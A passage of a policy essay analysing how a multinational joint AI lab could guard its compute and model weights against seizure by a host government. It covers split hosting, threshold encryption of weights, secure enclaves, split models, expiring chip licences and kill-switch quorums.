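Bostrom's counter-seizure could still deter the United States, because a lopsided split leaves valuable compute where the other governments could seize it. In MacAskill's version, the United States would own 52% of the project. If it could use the compute in proportion to its ownership, it would have the use of 10.4 of the 20 units. If it seized the American half and the others seized the rest, it would have 10. It would end up with slightly less compute, though it would escape the rules on how to use its part.

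The United States also wouldn't be the only country with the model after a seizure, if the foreign sites had a usable copy. That would lower S, the value of exclusive control in the condition for seizure, at least until American researchers used their larger stock of chips to train a better model. If only the American site had the weights, the other governments would be seizing useful hardware without the model they had helped pay for. MacAskill's rule on where the chips are located wouldn't settle this, so the members would also need a rule on where up-to-date copies of the weights are stored.

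A government's threat to take over the local data center is more believable than a threat to bomb the lab, because the takeover would gain it an asset. It could also act within a day, much sooner than an embargo would have any effect.

But a careful American government would prepare first. It could copy the newest weights to the United States and delete them elsewhere, or call home the engineers who ran the foreign sites. If an American company operated those sites, the government could also act through that company. The other hosts could reduce this risk by training local staff and keeping backups that nobody could delete from abroad.

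The host countries would also need to agree on when to seize their sites. Bostrom would allow counter-seizure if the United States broke its side of the bargain, but a long safety review or a delayed visa might be an honest mistake rather than a breach. A host that thought another was about to act might seize its own site while the model was still there, so a false alarm could break up the lab.

A counter-seizure might help only the member that carries it out. If the foreign half of the compute were in Germany, Japan would have no data center to seize and would have to trust Germany to share. The members could agree in the treaty that, after a seizure, the remaining sites would continue as the joint lab under the remaining members' control. Germany would then violate the treaty if it kept the chips for itself.

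### More hosts and more copies

Each additional host is another government that could seize part of the lab. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 2% chance of seizing its site in a given year. With one host, the members have a 2% chance of losing all the chips. With five hosts that hold equal shares and act independently, they have a 9.6% chance of at least one seizure, but each seizure takes only a fifth of the chips. The members' average loss is the same with five hosts as with one, but they are much less likely to lose all the chips at once.

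Splitting the compute doesn't protect the weights in this way, because a thief needs only one complete copy. If each of five sites had a 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would also be 9.6%. A more careful lab might keep each site's risk lower, but it would have to protect five buildings and their staff.

Belfield wants American security agencies to guard the clusters because he thinks the protection at AI companies is far too weak against a foreign intelligence service. He notes that strict security can mean intrusive vetting, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices. A lab with several hosts would have to persuade each government either to enforce rules like these or to let another country's officers guard the sites on its soil.

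A lab with sites in several countries might also take longer to finish. In the Carnegie model, a German data center takes a year and a half longer to start running than an American one.

The lab wouldn't necessarily have to wait for every member's site to be ready before it began training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues added extra groups of chips while a small model was training, and finished sooner without hurting its performance. They also combined two generations of Google's chips in one run, so members with older machines might be able to contribute. But if the lab started in the United States, the other members would have nothing to seize in return until their own sites were ready.

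Smaller sites can be easier to power. Sevilla and Troynikov report that American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. They chose their 23 sites near gas plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. A lab could get this advantage from several sites in one country, without adding another government that might seize them. To get any protection from its host, it would need sites in more than one country. I expect two or three countries would provide most of that protection, and the lab would have fewer copies of the model to guard than if it used five countries.

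## Can the model be locked so that no host can run it alone?

A host that seizes a site gains little from the weights stored there if it can't read them. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" therefore proposes encrypting the weights, "if technically feasible", and giving each founding member a part. Forethought's version of the plan lets the founders decrypt the model only if two-thirds of them agree. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes the idea, but his draft treaty has no clause on it.

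With nine founders, two-thirds means six. The rule counts each country equally, so the United States would have one part in nine despite its 52% of the votes. Even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, it would be one country short. The other four founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could block any decryption by refusing together.

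Six founders could also unlock the model without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six. Such a group would have only about 11% of the votes, so it could never lawfully release or deploy the model, but it could still open the lock. The founders could prevent this by adding a second lock to which only the United States had the key. That would match the voting rules, under which no proposal can reach two-thirds without American votes. But if the United States then seized its half of the compute, the other members could seize theirs and still be unable to unlock the model.

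### Two points and a line

MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to divide the power to decrypt. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. It works because two points determine a straight line, but one point does not.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, and uses the line

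f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at x = 0.

If the first two holders meet, they see that the line rises by 3 in one step, and they go back one step from 8 to get 5. If the first and third meet, they see that the line rises by 6 in two steps, which gives the same slope and the same answer.

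A holder who has only the 8 learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 8, and a secret of 12 would fit with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves 8 after subtracting 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all 17 are still equally likely, no matter how fast the holder's computer is.

For six of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

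f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (mod p)

Here s is the secret and p is a prime larger than any possible secret. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, but five are compatible with every possible s.

### Why members would share a key

Each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret. If the founders split the weights of a two-terabyte model directly, each would have to store two terabytes, and six of them would have to combine their files whenever they wanted to use the model. It is much easier to encrypt the weights once with an ordinary 32-byte key and split only the key. The encrypted file can then be stored at any site, and a diplomat can carry a share of the key home on a card.

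The members could also replace the shares without changing the file, for example when a founder left. But anyone who had ever seen the whole key could still decrypt every copy of the file. The lab would need to create a fresh key for each new model without showing the key to anyone.

A scheme that keeps out a host can also keep out the owners. If any six of nine key shares unlock the model, the owners can lose three, but losing a fourth makes the model permanently unreadable. Four founders in a dispute could have the same effect by refusing to take part, and four of the smaller ones would have only 7.5% of the votes between them.

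### The internet's root key

A key with several guardians has protected part of the internet since 2010. The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers check that these addresses are genuine. All these signatures depend on one root key. The non-profit company Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps it for ICANN, the Californian organisation that coordinates internet names.

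The root key is stored in devices that are never connected to a network. They can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). About every three months, PTI holds a public ceremony to use the key. Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their smart cards and stay for as long as the device is active. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the officers can't be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. (IANA is the name for the work that PTI does.) PTI tries to have a fourth officer at each ceremony in case one can't finish, along with witnesses, an outside auditor and separate people to open the two safes, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*.

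PTI protects the backups much as a joint lab might protect its weights. It encrypts them with another key, splits that key into seven shares, and gives the shares to seven people. Any five of them can restore the key. Once a year, the shareholders have to prove that they still have their shares.

All the root KSK hardware is in the United States. PTI held the ceremony of 30 April 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026), and the next on 12 August in El Segundo, California (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires PTI to keep its primary operations and systems in the country. Hawker's *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (2025) argued for moving one site to somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland. George Michaelson formally asked for a public review of sites abroad and suggested Geneva or Singapore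 (ICANN, *Public Comment*, 2025). The team reviewing the contract decided that his request was outside its remit and passed it on (ICANN, *Public Comment Summary Report*, 2025).

The officers come from around the world. But their smart cards stay in deposit boxes at the site, and each officer takes home only the metal key to a box, according to RIPE NCC (2020). IANA's policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the devices. A host that occupied the building could therefore break into the boxes and take the cards. PTI itself has drilled open the boxes of two officers who had resigned, according to ICANN (2020). When the lock on a safe failed in February 2020, drilling it open took about 20 hours, according to Davies in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*.

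The arrangement was also relaxed when the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling in April 2020. Four of them handed their credentials to staff, who stood in for them and signed enough material for nine months instead of three. Everyone involved seems to have acted in good faith, and the ceremony took place on camera. But a joint lab's host could declare an emergency too, so the members should keep their shares in their own countries and be very careful about who may act for them.

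The root key is a good precedent for getting people from different organisations to guard a secret together, but a weaker one for resisting a host, because the United States has never tried to seize it. PTI also needs the key for only a few hours at a time, and the officers can watch while it is in use, whereas a joint lab's users would want to use the model continuously.

### The lock has to open

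Ordinary chips can't run a model while its weights are encrypted, so the members would have to decrypt the weights and load them into machines in the host's building. If the host took over the building while the model was running, the decrypted weights would already be there. Encrypting the stored weights protects the model well when the machines are off, but a busy lab almost never turns them off.

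A lock is meant to lower p, the host's chance of making the seized assets work, but p hardly changes if the host can copy the model from a running machine. The host could make that copy months before seizing the lab.

The members could run the model inside protected chips, compute on the weights without decrypting them, or never bring all the weights together at one site.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's operator, because the data is readable only inside the enclave and encrypted outside it. Before the enclave receives any secrets, the chip can produce a signed report of the software the enclave is running. Each founder could have a server at home that checked this report before releasing its share of the model's decryption key. The enclave would combine six shares and decrypt the model internally, so no person would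 see the key.

The signed report gives the members some control over how the host uses the model. They could approve only software that answers requests from authorised users and has no function for exporting the weights. If the host changed the program, the report would change and the founders' servers would withhold their shares. Someone would have to review each new version, though, and six governments might do this too slowly for the engineers.

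The founders also couldn't hold a ceremony each time a machine restarted. If a lab had 100,000 chips and each failed once a year, about 274 would fail a day. The servers in the members' capitals would have to approve routine restarts automatically, which would make those servers attractive targets for hackers.

Enclaves slow language models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared models running on Nvidia's H100 chips with and without this protection. With it on, the chips produced 4–8% less text in the same time, and the loss shrank when they handled more work at once.

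But in 2025 several groups of researchers with physical access to the machines defeated enclaves from leading chipmakers. A host would have that access every day. Chipmakers have mostly designed enclaves to stop hackers and dishonest administrators, not a government that owns the building and has plenty of time. Members could post their own guards and inspectors beside the machines to make it harder for the host to work on a chip unnoticed. This would raise q, the chance of catching a host that copies in secret, but guards would be much less useful once soldiers arrived.

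The signed reports create another difficulty if the host is the United States, because the members would be relying on Nvidia, AMD and Intel, all American companies, to vouch for the chips. The US government might order one of them to help it bypass the protection. The company could resist in court, as Anthropic did over its contract, but the members might not hear about a secret order.

### Computing without decrypting

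The members wouldn't need to rely on the building's security if the machines inside never held the weights in readable form. One way to do this is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. The host could run the calculation, but the members would have to decrypt the result. Craig Gentry built the first working scheme in 2009.

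Another way is to compute on secret shares. In the example above, the secret 5 became the shares 8, 11 and 14. Suppose a second secret, 4, uses the line 4 + 2x, so its shares are 6, 8 and 10. Each holder adds its two shares, and after wrapping around at 17 the results are 14, 2 and 7. These lie on the line 9 + 5x, so any two holders can recover the sum, 9, without anyone revealing the 5 or the 4.

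Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine. All three holders therefore have to take part, and they must exchange messages to turn the result back into shares of a line. A language model does billions of multiplications for every word. Even when the holders process many at once, they have to send each other a lot of data, and sites on different continents would spend much of the time waiting for it.

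A six-of-nine threshold also rules out the standard method for multiplying secrets. Each secret lies on a curve of degree five, so the product of two secrets lies on a curve of degree ten. Determining that curve takes 11 points, but the nine founders hold only nine. The standard method would work with a threshold of five, but all nine founders would then have to stay online. Other methods can keep the threshold at six, but they are less efficient.

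The speeds are still very low. *PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that took five minutes to produce a single token, a word or part of one, from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take about 42 hours. Three servers held shares of both the weights and the user's text, and the system was secure as long as no two of them colluded.

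Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly. *Cachemir* (2026) reports running dozens of times faster than two 2025 designs on ordinary processors, and taking less than 100 seconds per token on a graphics chip for a model with 8 billion weights. Without encryption, a chip can produce around 100 tokens a second from a model of that size, so encryption still makes it roughly 10,000 times slower. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about three and a half hours per token.

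The comparison also makes encryption look more efficient than it would be for a joint lab. Most of this research, including *Cachemir*, aims to hide a customer's text from the company that runs the model, and that company can read its own weights. A joint lab would also need to hide the weights from the host, which makes each multiplication require more computation.

### Splitting the model between sites

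A language model is a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes another list to the next, so different sites can run different layers. Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues explored an early version of this in *Split learning for health* (2018). They wanted hospitals to train a model together without sharing patients' records, so each hospital ran the first layers and sent only the output of those layers to a central server. A joint lab would split the model so that no one host has all the layers.

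The intermediate numbers take up little data. If each layer of a large model passes on 16,000 numbers at two bytes each, a site sends about 32 kilobytes per token, compared with two terabytes for the whole model. The delay matters more, because every token has to go through every site before the model can start the next one. With three sites and 40 milliseconds between them, the network adds 0.12 seconds per token, or 20 minutes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. With nine sites from Germany to New Zealand and 80 milliseconds between them, the same answer would take two hours. The sites could keep their chips busy with other users' requests in the meantime, but the delay would be a problem for users who needed a quick answer.

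A patient host might still collect the missing layers from other sites by spying. Researchers at Pluralis, the company that trained a model in pieces over the internet, proposed a defence in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025). Neighbouring sites regularly change their layers in ways that cancel out. If one site's layer multiplies by the table of numbers A and the next by B, a random table T can turn them into TA and BT⁻¹. Together they still give

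BT⁻¹ × TA = BA

With single numbers, one site might multiply by 2 and the next by 3, for a combined factor of 6. After the change, they might multiply by 10 and 0.6, which also gives 6. A spy who stole the 2 before the change and the 0.6 after it would get 1.2, which is useless.

Changing the layers every 30 seconds added 3% to the time needed to run the model and 1.6% to training time. In the experiments, repairing a model stitched together from mismatched pieces took at least 60% as much training data as training from scratch. The tests used models of about half a billion and one billion weights, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a frontier model. The method also doesn't protect against hosts that pool their pieces from the same moment.

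Splitting the model's layers among nine founders would normally mean that all nine were needed to run it. To let any six founders run it, but no five, the lab would need to store copies of each piece in several countries. Any six countries must have every piece between them, so each piece has to be in at least four countries. Every group of five must lack something, so for each group there has to be a piece that only the other four have. There are 126 groups of five, so the lab would need 126 pieces, each stored in four countries. Each country would have 56 of them, or 44% of the model.

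Five countries acting together would then lack just one piece, less than 1% of the model, and could probably train a replacement. Their combined shares could be nearly as useful as the whole model, whereas five shares under Shamir's scheme reveal nothing about the key. A host that already had 44% of the layers and a lot of its own compute might not need partners, though it would have to do much more retraining. Splitting the model is therefore more useful for delaying a host than for preventing it from running the model alone.

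### What could protect a frontier model today

| Method | Cost of running the model | Whom members must still trust | Ready for a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | 4–8% less output on H100s | The chipmaker, and whoever can touch the machines | Yes |
| Encrypted or secret-shared computation | Roughly 10,000 times slower or worse | Nobody at the site, but not too many key holders may collude | No |
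| Split model | A few per cent in small tests, plus delays between sites | The other hosts, not to pool their pieces | Possible, but untested at that size |

Only enclaves could now protect a frontier model while it serves many users. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models to customers who run them in their own data centers, and it relies on Nvidia's enclaves to protect the weights. A host government would have better engineers than a customer such as a bank and a much stronger motive to break into the machines, since the bank can already rent the model and would risk a lawsuit.

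In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues recommended enclaves but thought that no AI company could yet withstand the most capable states' best-funded operations. They expected companies to need help from national security agencies to do so. A joint lab in the United States would be seeking that help from the government it was trying to lock out.

The members could run the model in enclaves and split its layers across two or three countries. A host that defeated the enclaves at its own site would then still have only some of the layers. This would slow the model down, but much less than encrypted computation would, and it would suit research tasks that run for hours better than conversations. Delaying a host by even a year could be enough, because models go out of date quickly.

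### During training

A model is harder to protect while the lab is training it. The chips constantly exchange data, and with enclaves they have to encrypt everything they send and decrypt everything they receive. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that with four protected chips, each training step took eight times as long on average as without protection, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between them in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown considerably, but there is no public test of a frontier training run inside enclaves.

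Encrypted computation is even less suitable for training, since training a large model takes far more arithmetic than answering a question. The Pluralis method has the lowest overhead in theory and was designed for training as well as use, but the sites would have to exchange much more data during training than when the model is answering questions. At 32 kilobytes per token, a batch of 10 million tokens would send about 320 gigabytes across each border between sites, and the corrections sent back would add the same amount again.

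Engineers also change the training software constantly and inspect the model when something goes wrong. If six governments had to approve each change, the lab would fall behind its competitors. If they approved changes automatically, an engineer under the host's orders could add a few lines that copied the weights. The members could let engineers experiment freely on small models and require approval only for code used on the large one.

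For now, protecting a frontier model during training would depend mostly on guards, vetted staff and close monitoring of whatever leaves the building, all of which the host could overrule. The members can at least make sure that a seizure doesn't leave the host with the only copy. Training software regularly saves the weights so that work can resume after a breakdown. The lab could encrypt each saved copy, send it to a site in another country, and let any six founders together unlock it.

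## Should members be able to disable seized chips?

A host that seized the data center but couldn't read the lab's model could still use the chips to train its own. Several proposals would therefore let the other members disable the chips from abroad. Nobody has done this to a seized AI data center, so the evidence comes from the proposals, designs for the hardware, and a few cases of other machines with remote locks.

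### Three kinds of switch

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would put kill switches in the project's data centers to guard against an American takeover, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to them. He doesn't say whether one leader could use a switch alone, and his draft treaty doesn't mention the switches.

The United States would be one of the nine, so it would have a switch too. In the earlier example, 75 of the world's 100 units of compute were on American soil, including 10 that belonged to the lab. The other members had only the lab's 10 foreign units. If any one member could act alone, the United States could seize the lab's American chips and shut down its foreign ones on the same day. The other members would presumably shut down the American chips in return. The United States would then have 65 working units and its partners would have none.

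A milder variant, which MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden in a note, avoids this. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own, but not the others', at any time if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. But the protection depends heavily on the fractions. If they matched the founders' equity shares, the eight smaller founders would own 22% of the chips, or about 4.5 of the lab's 20 units. Even if all of those were in the United States, these founders could destroy less than half of what the United States had seized.

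A member that destroyed its chips would also lose its investment. Abecassis and colleagues projected a figure of $5.7 billion for a leading cluster, which makes a one-ninth share worth about $630 million. The prospect of that loss would discourage a member from acting on a weak suspicion, but it might also make the member hesitate during a real seizure.

Bostrom devotes one sentence to a third version, an "n-out-of-m multisignature mechanism" that would disable critical AI hardware remotely under certain conditions. A set number of key holders, such as three of nine, would each have to sign the command with a digital key. He doesn't suggest how many should sign or what the conditions should be.

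Remote locks have worked on simpler machines. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, where the thieves reportedly found that someone had locked it remotely. ASML, the Dutch company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, can reportedly disable those in Taiwan if China invades. A host government would have much better engineers than the thieves did, and it would control every cable into the building.

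### Licences that run out

The simplest kind of kill switch waits for a stop signal, which a host in control of the cables can block. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that whoever has the chip decides what information reaches it. They think the only reliable off switch is a licence that expires. The chip would work only while it had a current licence, a small file carrying the members' digital signatures. The members would stop the chip by not signing the next licence.

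Finnveden's variant has the same weakness, because a command to destroy a chip is also a signal that the host can block. Each member could instead license its own chips and let the licences lapse. This would stop the chips without destroying them, so the members could start them again if the host backed down.

Petrie and colleagues propose a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" would check the signatures on each licence and block the chip if they were missing or out of date. The governments could require a majority of members, or all of them, to sign. The same rule could apply to software updates, so that a host couldn't install a version that lacks the licence check.

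If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped the chip's secrets, including the private key it uses to prove its identity. The manufacturer could also set the mechanism to ruin the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A host could therefore use the chip until the licence expired, but would lose it at once if it opened the enclosure.

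The length of the licence determines how long a host could use seized chips. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for compulsory software updates. With a licence that long, a host that seized the lab just after a renewal would have 90 days of computing, nearly enough for the 100-day training run that Sevilla and Troynikov described. A one-day licence would give the host a day at most, but any fault that stopped the members from signing for a day would also stop the lab. The licence could expire after a set number of calculations instead of on a date, which would prevent the host from extending it by tampering with the chip's clock.

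Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that the chips would still allow after their licence lapsed. It could include small clusters, ordinary scientific simulations, or answering questions with a model that governments had approved as safe. This would make the switch less frightening for hospitals or universities that shared the chips. But a joint lab should be careful about allowing approved models, because running the finished model may be what the host wants to do.

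### What exists so far

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) described FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected strong physical security and good verification software to take several years.

Some of the parts already exist, including Nvidia's secure enclaves and extensible open-source designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. For a first version, Petrie and colleagues suggest using the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center as its guarantee processor. Locks, seals and cameras would protect the server, and sensors that detected a break-in could make the server erase its memory and startup code.

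A joint lab that started soon would have to use existing chips, so it would care most about what engineers can add to them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, as well as new chip designs. A makeshift lock would probably delay a host's engineers much less than a purpose-built one. It might still be worth having, because each month of delay would make the seized chips a little less valuable.

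### Nvidia, China and Congress

Nvidia opposes kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993 that let officials read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users didn't trust it.

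These are good arguments against a secret switch that one government or company controls. They are weaker against FlexHEG, whose design would be public and whose switch could require several signatures. The members of a joint lab would also own the chips and have agreed to the switch, so they are more like co-owners of the car than the dealer. But a hacker who found a flaw in the guarantee processor might be able to stop every chip in the lab, however many signatures the switch required.

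Nvidia was also responding to China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that "remote shutdown" technology for Nvidia chips had matured, China Daily (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for controlling them remotely.

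The dispute shows how a government reacts when it suspects that foreigners can turn off its chips. MacAskill hopes that China might join his project, but China would be unlikely to accept a switch whose design it couldn't inspect. American-made chips would worry other members too, because a second switch hidden by the manufacturer might let the United States stop their chips while keeping its own running.

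The debate in Washington has mostly been about smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The current version would require exported AI chips to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 draft that would let periodic inspections satisfy the requirement and give the government up to a year to introduce it.

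The bill is close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's staff privately telling him "yeah, of course we can do this".

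On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

None of this would help much against a host, which could seize the chips without moving them. The tracking software would still show them in the right building. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that comes closer to what a joint lab would need. It would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The technology would be useful to a joint lab, but if only the US government could issue the licences, they would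 protect the United States from foreign hosts but not the other members from the United States.

### How many members should have to agree?

A switch that one member can use alone will stop almost any seizure, but it will also stop the lab whenever one member makes a mistake, loses its key to a hacker, or wants to win an argument about something else. Suppose each of nine members has a 2% chance a year of causing a wrongful shutdown. The chance that at least one does so is

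1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

Now suppose that when a seizure happens, each of the eight non-hosts has a 60% chance of reacting in time. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.999

The table extends this to larger quorums. All the probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation assumes members act independently. In the last column, the host is the United States, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand never act against it.

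| Members who must agree | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Seizure stopped in time | Seizure stopped if four allies side with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 95% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 83% | 13% |
| 5 | Less than one in a million | 59% | 0% |

Requiring two members instead of one to disable the chips prevents more than nine-tenths of wrongful shutdowns and reduces protection only slightly. A switch that requires five of the nine members almost never shuts the chips down wrongly, but it fails in about two out of five seizures. It can't work at all if the four allies side with the United States, because only four members are left.

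The best quorum depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the chance of a seizure is 2% a year and failing to stop one would be ten times as bad as a wrongful shutdown, a quorum of three is best, judging by the table's first three columns. If it would be a hundred times as bad, a quorum of two is best on the same basis. A quorum of two would also prevent the United States from shutting down the foreign half by itself.

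Real members wouldn't act independently. Forged evidence of a seizure could fool several governments at once, so larger quorums would disable chips by mistake more often than the table suggests. They would also fail to disable seized chips more often, since a host that confused one government about what was happening would probably confuse others.

With expiring licences, members would stop the chips by refusing to sign a renewal, so if any two members should be able to stop the lab, each renewal must need signatures from eight of the nine. For short licences, the members would want computers to sign automatically, and the 60% would be the chance that a government noticed the seizure and switched off its computer before the next renewal. If officials signed by hand instead, a slow or undecided government would help to stop the chips. That would be useful in a seizure, but it could also interrupt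 the lab's normal work when officials were away, such as on a public holiday.

### Striking at the switch

A host that planned to seize the lab would try to get around the switch beforehand. It could wait until the day after a licence renewal, or ask for an unusually long licence and give planned maintenance as the reason. It could hack the computers that sign the licences. As with enclaves, an American host might also order the chipmaker to help.

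The other members would know this and might feel pressure to use the switch while it still worked. The host might then seize the lab because it feared a shutdown, much as Germany took control of Gazprom's subsidiary when Gazprom was about to abandon it.

Expiring licences should reduce the pressure to act quickly, because the members wouldn't need to get a command through before the host cut the cables. They could spend the remaining days of a licence finding out what had happened. A lapsed licence is also easier to forgive than a destroyed cluster. But the host would keep intact chips, and its engineers could work on them for as long as they liked.

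Disabling seized chips cannot recover weights that the host has already copied and can run on other chips. Under the earlier figures for a lab without protection, the United States would net 70 by seizing it and 52 by cooperating. Even a switch that always worked would have to remove more than a fifth of the prize to change that decision. The lab's American half would be only 10 of the 75 units of compute on American soil, so disabling it would probably remove less than a fifth of the prize if the United States already had a readable copy of the model.

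A small host might have no other chips that could run the weights at scale, so a kill switch works best against hosts with the least compute of their own.

The members could make disabling seized chips work better against a large host by combining it with encryption. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that encrypt a model before it leaves them, so that only certain other approved chips can decrypt it. The host then couldn't read its copy of the model on its own chips, and the approved chips would stop working when their licences ran out. But this fails if one readable copy gets out before the seizure.

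### Sabotage from outside

Members without a switch could still threaten to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could already expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The attacks could begin with covert hacking and escalate, if necessary, to bombing data centers.

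Sabotage has advantages over a kill switch because it doesn't require the host's agreement and can reach chips that never belonged to the lab, including the other 65 units on American soil. Countries outside the project could also threaten sabotage, so a host that seized the lab might have to worry about China as well as its former partners.

An attack on an American data center is also much more dangerous than letting a licence lapse, which hurts nobody. An attack could start a war, so the threat is less believable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Hendrycks and his co-authors on the danger that AI which undermines deterrence could encourage first strikes. The agreement it proposes, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence, would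 rely first on measures such as sanctions and visa bans, but would still allow the coalition to disrupt a project if needed.

Timing also limits sabotage. Rivals can delay a training run by damaging the chips, but once the run is over, the host can copy the model to as many sites as it likes, and attackers would have to find them all. The lab's members would at least know when a run was due to finish, and could decide in advance what to do if the host took over that week.

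A government outside the project might also sabotage a joint lab that no host had seized, if it saw the lab as an attempt by its rivals to gain sole control. MacAskill proposes giving non-members a share of the equity and other benefits, partly to make them less hostile.

### Would a dominant host agree?

In the note that introduces Finnveden's variant, MacAskill writes of the kill switches he proposes that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." The switches would let much smaller countries stop the most important computers on American territory. If the American armed forces came to rely on the lab's models, a foreign government could interrupt those models during a war. Finnveden's variant should be easier to accept because the United States would keep control of its own chips, but for the same reason it would protect the other members less.

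Petrie and colleagues expect the most powerful states to agree only if they become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In their simple model, such an agreement lasts only if the other states detect cheating quickly enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race. The states must also put the chance of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and consider winning less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. The host in the earlier examples would fail the last condition, because it valued exclusive control at 100 and its share at 52.

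The best argument for the United States to accept a switch is Fearon's point that a rising state can gain by limiting its own power. If the other founders would refuse to join without a switch, the United States would have to weigh accepting one against losing their money, researchers and chipmaking equipment. It might also prefer a lapsed licence to the threat of sabotage. The other founders would need to insist together before construction began, since the United States could build a lab with only some of them.

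Smaller hosts would probably accept a switch much more readily. A Gulf state that needs American export licences already accepts foreign conditions on its chips, and Nvidia's new tracking rules apply only outside the United States. So a switch would work best against the countries most likely to accept it.

Even if the United States agreed, it could gradually leave the arrangement. Petrie and colleagues point out that a state that can produce chips could start making them without the guarantee processor. As the lab's chips aged, the United States could buy these unlicensed chips for its national data centers while keeping every promise about the old ones. The other members could try to forbid this in the treaty, but they would then have to inspect chip factories as well as the lab.
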